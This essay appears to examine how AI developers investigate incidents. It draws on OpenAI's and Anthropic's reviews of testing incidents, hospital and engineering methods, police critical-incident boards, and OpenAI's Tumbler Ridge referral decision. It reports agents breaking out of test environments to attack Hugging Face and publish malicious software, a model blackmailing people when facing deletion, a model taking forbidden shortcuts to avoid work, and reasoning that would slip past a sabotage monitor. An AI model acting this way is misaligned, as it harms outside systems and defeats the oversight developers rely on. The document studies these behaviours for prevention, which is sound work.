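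The knowledge column also shows whether information reached the people who needed it. On 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Between them, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over a server, but perhaps no single person knew all of this. Different people may have received one warning each, but a list of events would make it look as if the company as a whole had received three increasingly serious ones.

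Reviewers can then ask what would have happened if each decision had gone the other way. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably not have been enough to protect Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from runs that began on or after 7 July. A pause would have helped if staff had used it to find out how the agents were moving around and had not resumed the tests until they knew.

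Acting in late May might also have limited what the internal research model behind most of the attack learned in training. It was being trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available, so it may have learned to look for such things. OpenAI could test this by training two smaller models, one with the affected runs and one without, and comparing them.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents in training and testing. Its mention of hindsight leaves open whether staff could have recognised those signals at the time. A review should answer that question for each signal, because a new rule can help only with signals that staff can recognise without hindsight.

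### Listing the contributing factors

Reviewers who list only the factors that come to mind will miss some, so it helps to work through a set of categories, such as the three Ezell and colleagues use.

System factors are lasting features of the AI system, such as its training data, training methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

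Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the system. They include how someone set the task, which tools were available, and what information the agent had or lacked. For example, an agent may have more access than its task requires, or may be unable to see a tool's error messages.

Cognitive errors are observable failures by the agent to notice or understand something, choose sensibly, or carry out its choice properly. The term does not imply that a model thinks like a person. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they result from system and contextual factors. A review that concludes only that "the agent misunderstood its instructions" therefore hasn't explained why the incident happened.

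The Hugging Face break-in had factors in every category. The main model was unusually persistent, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products use to measure what the models could do. Some of the test tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents shared a server meant to supply them with software. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks.

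The agents also misunderstood the test. They could already produce the answers it asked for, but many believed that the scorer would check how they got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The investigators concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers, which The Decoder and others had initially reported as the goal. This affects the corrective action, because moving the answers somewhere safer would have left the agents with the same reason to attack.

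None of the three categories has an obvious place for the advice of 27 June. Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to explain the behaviour of agents, but a developer also has to explain its own behaviour. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences. An AI developer should add a similar category for staffing, thresholds, reporting lines and decisions to continue or resume.

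### Testing each factor

Each possible cause on the list is a hypothesis until reviewers have asked what would have happened without it. For human decisions, they usually have to reason from the timeline. They can often test software by restoring the old configuration and trying the same action. For a model's behaviour, they can rerun the model with one thing changed and count how often it repeats the behaviour.

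The hypotheses should include ordinary ones. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists causes familiar to security staff, such as poisoned training data and hidden instructions from an attacker. It also lists the default assumption that the model caused harm while working as built, without anyone attacking it.

Even when nobody attacked the model, reviewers need to know whether it made a mistake or knowingly went against its user's wishes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, the developer could simply require a person's approval for destructive commands. But if it intended to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around that requirement, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive controls.

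The article collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation. In one, most of a model's apparent self-preservation depended on a single sentence in the test. Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in a fictional scenario when it faced deletion, but the prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, though 18% is hardly reassuring.

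*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a two-step method for investigating why a model took an action. Researchers first read the model's reasoning for possible causes, then change the environment to test them. Because nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action, they rely on agreement between independent experiments.

In one of their cases, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had a coding task that it could not finish properly without first fixing many old errors. In 13% of runs, it used a forbidden shortcut instead. If the model was avoiding work, it should have used the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised other people to leave the errors alone, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work. They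 were less sure whether it knew that its user would object. It did not try to hide the shortcut when they gave it a chance, but it might have suspected a test.

A model's explanation of its own behaviour can suggest hypotheses but is unreliable for choosing between them. *Why did my model do that* studied a model that sometimes reported a company's wrongdoing to outsiders. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed the model's behaviour more than any other edit, yet the model cited another motive more often than ethics.

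Reruns need enough repetitions to be informative. Anthropic has built an automated system that collects 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, and then runs 5 to 15 experiments to explain it. Thirty runs are enough to reveal large effects. But if a model misbehaves about half the time, two sets of 30 runs can differ by up to about 25 percentage points by chance, so a smaller apparent improvement may not be real.

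Factors can also work together, so testing them only one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment in 3% of runs with an impossible task, 2% with a shared message board, and 40% with both. Removing either factor when both are present would prevent more than 90% of the break-outs. A reviewer who removes only the task would therefore call the task the cause, and one who removes only the message board would call the board the cause, though both measured correctly.

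Reviewers can also make the opposite error. If an agent could have escaped through either of two security gaps, closing only one would not have stopped it, so a reviewer who tests each gap separately might wrongly rule out both as causes. Reviewers should therefore test the most plausible factors together as well as separately.

OpenAI ran a test of this kind after the Hugging Face incident. It built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around a hacking test, and found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the bare test set-up contributed a great deal, but it doesn't establish that the same instructions would have restrained 1,200 agents that were encouraging one another.

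### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's reviews of its testing incidents show what can go wrong when reviewers stop at the first cause that passes this kind of test. In its July account, Anthropic blamed operations more than the models. It had told the models in these hacking exercises that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises.

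The open connection contributed to the incidents. In its second account, on 9 September, Anthropic still believed that they would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But the July account was wrong to use the open connection to explain the models' behaviour as well. It stated that Claude "believed" the real systems were part of the simulation, based on reasoning in which the models had repeatedly written that they were.

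That explanation soon became less convincing, when Mythos 5 attempted an attack during testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. As Anthropic acknowledged, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured connection could not explain the attempt.

Anthropic then ran experiments on the July incidents. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 had published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Several of the results below contradict what Anthropic thought or hoped in July.

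| Anthropic's view in July | Test | Result reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 took the real internet for a simulation | Show other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately | They read 79% of it as a sign of a real system, while the original had clearly done so for about 1% |
| It acted as it did because of that false belief | Add signs that the systems were real, just before it committed to its plan | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted against outside systems about as often as before |
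| A prompt with clear limits would probably have kept it off the internet | Insert a reminder of which systems were in bounds | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the action, but 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| A newer research model stopped by itself, a hopeful sign | Rerun that model from earlier points | It continued the attack in most reruns |

Anthropic called the two faults it found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 did not change course when it had only strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic told it so unambiguously, it abandoned its original way of publishing the software in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same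 thing.

The models also differed, which a single explanation had obscured. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Opus 4.7 needed to check whether it had permission, so training it to notice that a target is real would do little.

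Mistakenly believing Mythos 5's explanation could have had practical consequences. Anthropic tested a new automated monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's reviewers had made much the same mistake in July, and if they had not looked again, they might have relied on a monitor with the same weakness.

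The September account has limits too. The reruns began partway through each incident, so a model might have continued misbehaving because it had already started. Anthropic also had other models simulate outside systems' replies and grade many of the results, and its staff could not check every grade. Answers to follow-up questions were unstable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when it believed it was writing a private note.

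Anthropic also examined training to find out where the biased reasoning came from, one of the questions METR wants every serious investigation to answer. It found no single root cause. Examples of the reasoning appeared in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding it.

A more careful finding in July would have been that the open connection made the incidents possible and that Anthropic did not yet know how much the models' own behaviour had contributed. That would have kept the question about the models' behaviour open, whereas people have little reason to keep investigating once an explanation seems complete.

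### Root cause analysis and its critics

Hospitals have had similar problems with root cause analysis, a family of methods for tracing an event back to the underlying conditions that produced it. Hospitals borrowed it from industries such as engineering and aviation. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) accepts that it can be useful in medicine, but argues that hospitals adopted it without enough attention to what made it work elsewhere.

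"The problem with root cause analysis" sets out eight problems with the method as used in healthcare, several of which apply directly to AI companies. The name leads people to look for a single root cause when most incidents have many. Investigators under pressure may settle on an explanation that suits the organisation. The resulting remedies are often weak, such as reminding staff to be careful. Each hospital also tends to examine its own incidents in isolation, so others don't learn from them. In AI, a single incident may involve a model developer, a tool maker and a hosting company, so a review confined to one of them can easily miss factors at the other two.

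Reviewers of mental health care have raised similar objections. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a survey of research on community mental health services, found that root cause analysis was the dominant approach in over 80% of the literature. Some of those studies concluded that investigators rarely find a root cause in this field, and that the method is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide. Serious AI incidents are also rare and complex, and depend on behaviour that is hard to predict.

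The best-known version is the "five whys", in which investigators ask why an event happened, then ask why about each answer until they reach something they can fix. The World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote it. *The problem with ‘5 whys’* (Card, 2016) points out that the method's popularity does not rest on evidence that it works. The method might go as follows when applied to Anthropic's July account.

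1. Why did the models break into real systems? They could reach the internet.
2. Why could they reach it? The test environment had an open connection.
3. Why was the connection open? Anthropic and its partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up.
4. Why did neither of them notice? They had not checked every route to the internet or watched the tests as they ran.
5. Why not? A fictional exercise seemed to carry little risk.

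The first answer excludes the models' behaviour, so no later question can address it, even though every answer is plausible and the last one leads to a sensible corrective action. Someone who began with "They ignored signs that the systems were real" would have reached a different root cause in five equally reasonable steps.

Fault-tree analysis, an older engineering method, avoids this by letting each event have several causes, each with its own branch. It has had some use in AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites work by Mylius, who used language models to suggest causes from incident reports, but the paper describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

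### A systems-based alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method that treats an accident as a failure of control. In any organisation, some people and machines are supposed to keep others within safe limits, and they need accurate information to do it. An analyst using CAST first draws this control structure, from the equipment up to senior managers and regulators, and then asks why it did not prevent the loss.

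According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the analyst records each part of the structure's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the circumstances that explain them, and any mistaken beliefs about the situation. The aim is to understand why people's behaviour made sense to them. The following table applies this to OpenAI's chronology, with responsibilities inferred from each group's role and questions where OpenAI has not explained the circumstances.

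| Group | Responsibility | Unsafe action or omission | What it did not know | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that saw the message board in May | Report unexpected behaviour | The board stayed in use | How agents would later use it | Whom was the team supposed to tell, and what happened if it did? |
| On-call staff on 27 June | Advise whether a test should continue | Advised against the need to stop | That agents already controlled a server | What rule or habit guided the advice? |
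| Staff who restarted the tests on 7 July | Make sure that it was safe to resume | Resumed after closing the known weaknesses | That the server had another flaw | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence? |
| Leaders responsible for incident response | Connect separate warnings | Did not treat them as one problem | That the message board existed | Why had the earlier reports not reached them? |

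The table contains no root cause. If reviewers used the five whys, they might stop at the on-call staff, because their advice is the most conspicuous decision in the sequence. With CAST, reviewers also examine the reports that did not reach the leaders and the approval of the restart. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at either point, even if the on-call staff had given the same advice.

In *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, Wong (2021) gives a related reason for using the method in hospitals, where in-depth analyses often focus on front-line staff's errors and blame the staff. Leveson was one of Wong's advisers, so the thesis is not an independent test of Leveson's method.

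CAST takes trained people and a lot of time. Since almost every part of an organisation could have done something differently, it can also produce a long list of weaknesses without showing which matter most. Nor can it establish why a model behaved as it did. An analyst using CAST could still write "believed that it was in a simulation", as Anthropic did in July, in the column for mistaken pictures.

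A developer can reduce this burden by using CAST only for incidents at severity levels 1 and 2, and a simple list of factors for the rest. For the serious incidents, reviewers should rerun the model to test any claim about its behaviour before adding the claim to the analysis. For each organisational weakness, they can then ask how many of the earlier warnings a fix would have caught and how many other kinds of incident it would help prevent, and rank the weaknesses accordingly.

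## How police forces review critical incidents

Once reviewers know why an incident happened, the organisation has to decide what to do about the people involved and about its rules. Police forces regularly make both decisions after a death in which every officer acted lawfully, and they have a separate procedure for each.

Police use the term "critical incident" for an event serious enough to require a special investigation. *Managing Officer-Involved Critical Incidents* (2025), the Police Executive Research Forum's guide for American police chiefs, defines the term to include any police shooting that injures someone and any other case in which an officer causes or contributes to a death or serious injury. In the Australian state of New South Wales, a senior officer called a region commander decides whether to declare a critical incident. Under the NSW Police Force's *Critical Incident Guidelines*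 (2026), in effect since 30 March, the commander can do so after a death or serious injury linked to police weapons, force, vehicles, custody or operations, or on public interest grounds alone.

Neither definition depends on fault, so police can apply either one within hours. But the American definition leaves out near misses, such as when an officer shoots at someone and misses.

### Three inquiries into one death

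The American guide calls for three inquiries after every critical incident.

| Inquiry | What investigators decide | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Whether the officer committed a crime | Charges, or none |
| Disciplinary | Whether the officer broke policy or departed from training | Retraining, a penalty, dismissal or no finding |
| Organisational | Whether policy, training, tactics, equipment or supervision should change | Changes to any of these |

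The inquiries cover different periods. After a shooting, criminal investigators concentrate on the moment the officer fired, because under most statutes the shooting's legality depends on what the officer reasonably believed then. Disciplinary investigators also look at whether the officer made the confrontation worse beforehand or was slow to give first aid afterwards. An organisational inquiry may go back years, to the design of a training course.

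According to the Police Executive Research Forum, an agency should never close a case after only the criminal and disciplinary inquiries. Some chiefs don't go even that far, and drop the disciplinary case once prosecutors decline to bring charges. In the forum's survey of 148 agencies, 47% put off the disciplinary inquiry until the criminal one was over, and one said waiting "gives us cover".

New South Wales combines the inquiries under a single team, which examines whether officers acted lawfully and followed policy. State law also requires the force to consider whether policies need to change and whether there are wider safety problems, so the investigation can't end with a finding that everyone complied. However, combining the inquiries gives witnesses a reason to withhold information, a problem that aviation avoids by keeping its inquiries separate.

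In England and Wales, police must refer deaths and serious injuries to an independent investigator. The College of Policing's *Operational review* (2013), national guidance last updated in 2021, also tells officers not to confer before giving their own accounts. If they have to confer, they should record the time, place, participants, topic and reason.

### Why prosecutors can't use compelled statements

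In the 1960s, New Jersey officials investigated police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. The investigators told the officers they could refuse to answer questions but would lose their jobs if they did. The officers answered, and prosecutors used their answers to convict them. In Garrity v. New Jersey (1967), the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the officers had not spoken freely.

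An American police department can order an officer to explain a shooting and can dismiss one who refuses. But prosecutors can't use the compelled answers, or any evidence they led to, against the officer. Under Kastigar v. United States (1972), prosecutors must show that their evidence came from a source wholly independent of those answers.

Leaks can therefore make evidence unusable. Suppose an officer tells disciplinary investigators where he threw a second weapon, an investigator mentions it to a detective, and the detective finds the weapon. Prosecutors may be unable to use it as evidence even if the detective would have searched there anyway, because they would have to prove that the tip played no part in finding it.

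Philadelphia's police department requires a statement from the officer within 72 hours, then bars its disciplinary investigators from sharing information with the criminal team. The Police Executive Research Forum warns that information often leaks through the chief, who hears it from one team and passes it to the other. Departments that doubt they can prevent this can delay the officer's interview until prosecutors have decided whether to bring charges, and carry out the rest of the disciplinary inquiry in the meantime. But prosecutors may take a long time to decide, and in New York the department has only 18 months to bring disciplinary charges.

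### What a review board decides

Many departments send the completed file to a force review board, usually a panel of senior officers that sometimes includes civilians. The board hears the investigators present the case, questions them, and then makes recommendations to the chief.

The best-known verdict is "within policy", which means that the officer's use of force followed the rules in effect at the time. This normally settles whether to punish the officer for using force, but not whether the officer could have avoided using it or whether the rules were good.

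Suppose two officers walk up to a man with a knife who is sitting in a parked car. He gets out and lunges, and one of them shoots him. The shooting may be within policy because the officer's life was in danger. A board that also judges tactics would ask why the officers went so close when they could have waited behind their own car. It might find that no sergeant had taken charge, or that the officers had been trained to move in quickly.

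In Los Angeles, a board separately assesses the officers' tactics, their decision to draw a weapon and their use of force, so it can disapprove of the tactics even when it finds the shooting within policy.

*Critical Incident Review Board 18-0198*, a report by the Tucson Police Department in Arizona on a shooting in April 2018, summarises the disciplinary findings. It then analyses policy, tactics and decision-making, supervision, equipment, use of force and training under separate headings, and ends with recommendations. Because supervision has its own heading, a board has to write something about the sergeants even if the officer did nothing wrong.

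Baltimore's board originally focused on the officer but now also examines the department. The department's deputy commissioner told the Police Executive Research Forum, without giving figures, that the board often found faults in training and supervision, and that many have not recurred since the department corrected them.

Boards can take months, so the forum also recommends a short tactical briefing within 72 hours to catch anything that needs fixing at once.

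The New South Wales Police Force sorts critical incidents into three levels, which determine how it investigates them. Its homicide squad normally handles Level 1, the highest, which includes deaths from police gunfire or physical force. Level 3, added this year, covers suicides and attempted suicides that police did not materially contribute to. Officers in Level 3 cases count as witnesses, and investigators have 72 hours to check whether the case belongs at a higher level. Everything else is Level 2. Commanders who are unsure between levels must choose the higher one.

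Level 3 saves effort, but it requires a commander to judge whether police contributed to a death before anyone has properly investigated it. The state's independent Law Enforcement Conduct Commission can object to the choice of level, but the commander only has to consider the objection.

### The Lex Street review

A sentinel event review brings together all the agencies involved in a bad outcome to look for weaknesses in the system, without punishing anyone. *Applying Sentinel Event Reviews to Policing* (Hollway and Grunwald, 2019) describes one of the first such reviews in American criminal justice.

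In December 2000, gunmen killed seven people in a house on Lex Street in Philadelphia. Police soon arrested four men, relying on a false confession from one of them and mistaken identifications by a survivor. Within weeks another man confessed, and police began to investigate him and three others. Prosecutors did not tell the first four men's lawyers about this until the eve of the trial. The four innocent men spent 18 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2002.

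The police department, the district attorney's office and the court agreed to a review in January 2014. Thirteen people took part, including three defence lawyers from the case and a reporter who had covered it. The agencies chose some members senior enough to get changes made, and looked for people known to work well with rival agencies.

The Quattrone Center, a criminal justice institute at the University of Pennsylvania, moderated the review. No agency wanted to show its files to the others, so each gave its files to the center, which built a timeline and shared what it learned without naming individuals. The center also conducted 20 interviews. A staff member ran each one with someone from outside Philadelphia who had done the witness's job. They took witnesses through events slowly and asked what the witnesses had known at each moment.

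Every recommendation had to be unanimous and address a cause the team had found in this case. The team agreed on eight causes, including those below.

| What the team found | What it recommended |
|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors trusted a false confession over a true one | Record interrogations, and have someone outside the investigation check confessions before charging |
| The survivor's account changed over several interviews | Interview witnesses fewer times, and compare their statements side by side |
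| A vacant post had removed a layer of supervision from the homicide unit | Keep two layers, especially in prominent cases |
| One judge orally allowed prosecutors to withhold evidence, and the next judge never learned of it | Give judges a checklist for handing over a case |

An outside interviewer was the first to identify the vacant post as a possible cause. The handover problem also complicated some defence lawyers' theory that prosecutors had deliberately broken the law by hiding the second investigation. The team found that a judge had given permission, but it could not establish why the lead prosecutor said nothing when the case changed hands, because he was terminally ill and took no part in the review.

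Hollway and Grunwald point out that nobody had proposed several of these changes in the previous 13 years. That is decent evidence that the review found things other inquiries had missed, but it doesn't show that the changes work. Hollway also moderated the review, so he was partly judging his own work.

The ground rules had drawbacks. Any agency could veto a recommendation, and the team dropped several. One member felt that the others were blaming detectives and stopped attending. About half of the people invited to an interview refused, even though the events were long past and the team had promised confidentiality.

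### Tucson's two deaths in custody

Tucson used the same method in 2020 after two men died within a month of each other while officers were restraining them. *How Tucson Police Handled a Death Like George Floyd's* (Billeaud and Catalini, 2024) reports that the disciplinary inquiries came to opposite conclusions about the officers' use of force.

| | Damien Alvarado, 22 March | Carlos Adrian Ingram-Lopez, 21 April |
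|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Taser, leg restraints, a knee on his back and a spit mask; held down for four minutes | Handcuffs, knees on his back and a spit mask; face down for 12 minutes |
| Finding on force | All officers cleared | Several policy violations |
| Discipline | Two officers, for foul language | Dismissal recommended for three officers |

The three officers in the Ingram-Lopez case resigned the day before the department finished its investigation, KGUN 9 reported. Prosecutors brought no charges, although they found "gross deviations from the standard of care" that the officers' training required, according to WHYY's *No charges against Tucson police officers in death of Carlos Ingram-Lopez*.

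The review board examined both deaths together. Its members included doctors, mental health professionals, critics of the police and representatives of the police union, according to the Arizona Daily Star. They identified 32 contributing factors and expressly declined to decide who was to blame. All 15 members agreed on 53 recommendations.

Both men had taken drugs, had heart problems and were extremely agitated, and both had masks over their faces that may have frightened them further. If Tucson had relied on the disciplinary findings, it might have treated one death as misconduct and the other as misfortune, and missed the conditions they shared.

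Prosecutors criticised the officers for not calling paramedics to Ingram-Lopez immediately, while the board recommended sending paramedics automatically to emergency calls involving drugs, so that help would not depend on an officer remembering to ask. The board also found that the call-taker could not speak Spanish with Ingram-Lopez's grandmother. Officers went to an "unknown trouble" call unprepared for what they met, a problem that penalising them could not have fixed.

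Tucson has since stopped using the masks and sends the fire department with police on narcotics calls. This Is Tucson (2020) reported that the city was also replacing "hog-tying" with a safer restraint system.

Under another change, the department's chief and two other senior officers now have to review the footage within two days of any death. The commander who investigated the Ingram-Lopez death had told her superior that "no force was used", and the department's leaders did not watch the video until 55 days after he died.

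The board found race the hardest subject, according to the Arizona Daily Star. No officer had said or done anything overtly racist, but members asked whether two white men would have died in the same way. Reviewers would need to compare many similar encounters, not just two, to answer that. The board recommended tracking arrest rates for people of color more closely.

### Do new rules change what officers do?

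The classic evidence comes from New York City, where in August 1972 the police department introduced shooting rules much stricter than state law, along with a new procedure for reviewing shootings. The rules included a ban on warning shots and restrictions on shooting at moving vehicles.

*Administrative interventions on police shooting discretion* (Fyfe, 1979) used records from 1971 to 1975 to compare reported police gunfire and serious assaults on officers before and after the change. The number of officers firing their guns each week fell by about 30%. Controversial shootings, such as those at fleeing suspects, fell most. Fyfe found no increase in police deaths or injuries, a danger that critics of strict rules often warn about.

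The decline was large and concentrated in the kinds of shooting that the rules restricted, which suggests that the reform worked. But Fyfe had no comparison city, and other things changed in New York during those years. The rules and the review procedure also took effect at the same time, so his results can't show whether the rules would have worked without anyone checking that officers followed them.

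Later research mostly supports him. White writes in *Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force* that many studies have found significant effects from such rules. Abraham Tennenbaum estimated in 1994 that police killings fell by about 16% nationally after the Supreme Court restricted shooting at fleeing suspects in 1985.

Rules have limits, though. White examined Philadelphia shootings from 1970–1978 and 1987–1992, separating on-duty from off-duty shootings. The city's policy restricted when officers could shoot but did not restrict carrying guns off duty, so it did not address one source of shootings. In a related 2001 article, he concluded that a police chief's own attitude could outweigh the written policy. Tucson's current chief similarly says that culture overrides policy.

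### Does accountability get in the way of prevention?

In *Police Shootings: Is Accountability the Enemy of Prevention?* (2019), Barbara Armacost, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that holding individual officers accountable can get in the way of preventing shootings. She criticises investigations that concentrate on whether an officer was justified in the final moments before a shooting. A department that finds the officer was justified has little reason to ask how the officer ended up in that situation. Otherwise, it can blame the officer and change nothing else. The threat of blame also discourages officers from talking about mistakes. She favours the kind of system-wide review that aviation and medicine use.

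The two Tucson deaths fit the first part of her argument well, since neither disciplinary result would have led to most of the board's recommendations. The evidence on candour is weaker, because half of those invited in Philadelphia refused to talk even though the review carried no threat of punishment.

There are also good reasons to keep individual accountability. Hollway and Grunwald accept that the assumption of good faith suits pilots better than police, because police have far more discretion and some abuse it. Pilots are also likely to die in crashes caused by their own recklessness. Hollway and Grunwald suggest looking for system causes first, then deciding whether anyone deserves punishment by applying the tests used in a just culture.

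Families may see a review that assigns no blame as an evasion. Alvarado's relatives sued, and their lawyer doubts that Tucson's police can change. The Lex Street team did not interview the four men who had been jailed, to avoid adding to their trauma, so its review lacked their account of what had gone wrong. European human rights law is stricter. Investigations of deaths caused by the state must let the next of kin take part and must be capable of leading to punishment.

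A union representative from Baltimore complained to the Police Executive Research Forum that departments stay silent when an officer acts properly but speak up when there may be a problem, and that prosecutors had left officers waiting years for a decision. Tucson put union representatives on its board, which may have made the recommendations easier for officers to accept.

Lawsuits are the biggest practical obstacle to these reviews, because a department's written account of its failings may be used against it in court. Philadelphia waited until the Lex Street claims were over, but litigation became a problem again when it tried to make reviews routine. *Instilling a Culture of Continuous Learning from Criminal Justice Systems Errors* (Hollway, 2021) reports that the team set aside one wrongful conviction case because the man was suing the city and his lawyer would not promise to keep the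 interviews out of the lawsuit. The team chose George Cortez's case instead, partly because he had died and a lawsuit was unlikely.

The Cortez review produced 20 recommendations, including better police records and more caution about eyewitnesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). But it was the only review the team completed under a three-year grant. New officials kept replacing those who had agreed to take part, and agencies nominated few cases.

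Follow-up is weak too. By the end of the Lex Street review, Philadelphia still had not fully kept an earlier promise to record homicide interrogations. Tucson has done better at making changes, but the public accounts of those changes don't compare deaths or injuries before and after.

### What an AI developer can borrow

The separate verdict on the organisation is the most useful part for AI developers to copy. In the email fraud example, a board would have to record conclusions on the policy, supervision, training and tools, as well as on the employee, before anyone could close the case.

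Several smaller practices also carry over easily:

- Staff write down what they remember before discussing the incident with each other.
- A senior manager reads the key transcripts within two days, rather than relying on a summary.
- A short meeting within 72 hours identifies urgent fixes, without claiming to explain the incident.
- Teams discuss other developers' incidents and ask what they would have done themselves.

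The Philadelphia model would suit incidents that involve several companies, such as the database deletion at Railway, because a company may not want the others to see its records. A neutral moderator could collect all the records and share the findings. But the companies should not copy the model's unanimity rule, because it would let the company most at fault veto the recommendation it particularly needed. They could instead publish majority recommendations with any dissents.

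Garrity restrains the government, not private employers, so prosecutors can generally use what an employee tells a private company under threat of dismissal. A court might apply it if the government had in effect directed the company's questions, as a federal judge found had happened in a 2019 case involving Deutsche Bank. Otherwise, the company should not suggest to employees that a compelled interview is protected as a police officer's would be.

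Developers also have less reason to excuse hasty decisions. The law makes allowances for police because they may have only a second to decide whether to shoot. OpenAI's staff had two days between discovering that agents had taken over a server and resuming the hacking tests, which was enough time to ask for a second opinion.

A developer has a large advantage over a police force because it can rerun a model under different conditions, whereas nobody can repeat a fatal shooting to see whether another rule would have prevented it. But Fyfe could count thousands of shots, and a developer may have only a few serious incidents a year, so to tell whether a new rule has changed what its staff do, it will usually have to count something more common, such as how often they pause a test after a warning.

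## Whether to write a new rule when nobody broke one

Police departments sometimes change their policies after a death in which every officer acted lawfully. AI developers have a similar choice when their staff follow the rules and people still come to harm. They can write a new rule, fix something else or change nothing. OpenAI faced this choice after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

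### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police.

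The managers decided against a referral to the police because they judged that the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account and kept the conversations but told nobody outside the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Next Web reports that 27 people were injured.

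O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the June decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. She wrote that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see at the time. She said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today.

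In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with mental health, behavioural and policing experts "several months ago". That work must have started before the shooting, although some coverage treats the new criteria as a response to it. O'Leary didn't say in the letter when the looser criteria took effect.

The threshold has hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still promises a referral when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The company changed what reviewers may accept as evidence of that risk.

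The letter also disclosed that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed a second account that Van Rootselaar used. The company found it only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on material from her chat history, reports that she moved to the second account soon after the ban. Between June 2025 and February 2026 she repeatedly discussed firearms, explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings with ChatGPT. The chatbot refused some requests but helped with others. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions.

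### Lawsuits, Canadian law and referrals since the shooting

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police. By then the mother of a badly injured girl had sued the company in British Columbia. She dropped that case to sue in California, where seven families' lawsuits began in April. Their lawyers told CityNews (*Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026) that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and that British Columbia often allows no compensation for the families of children who are killed.

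Witnesses, including pupils and teachers, filed another 30 suits in September. They want OpenAI's internal documents on the decision not to inform the police, according to Chiang (2026) in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*. The provincial government and the local school board sued on 21 September to recover public costs, including those of a new school. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts their suit as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court.

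Much of the province's case depends on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. A patient had told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Sharma points out that no court has applied this duty to an AI company. None of the claims has gone to trial yet.

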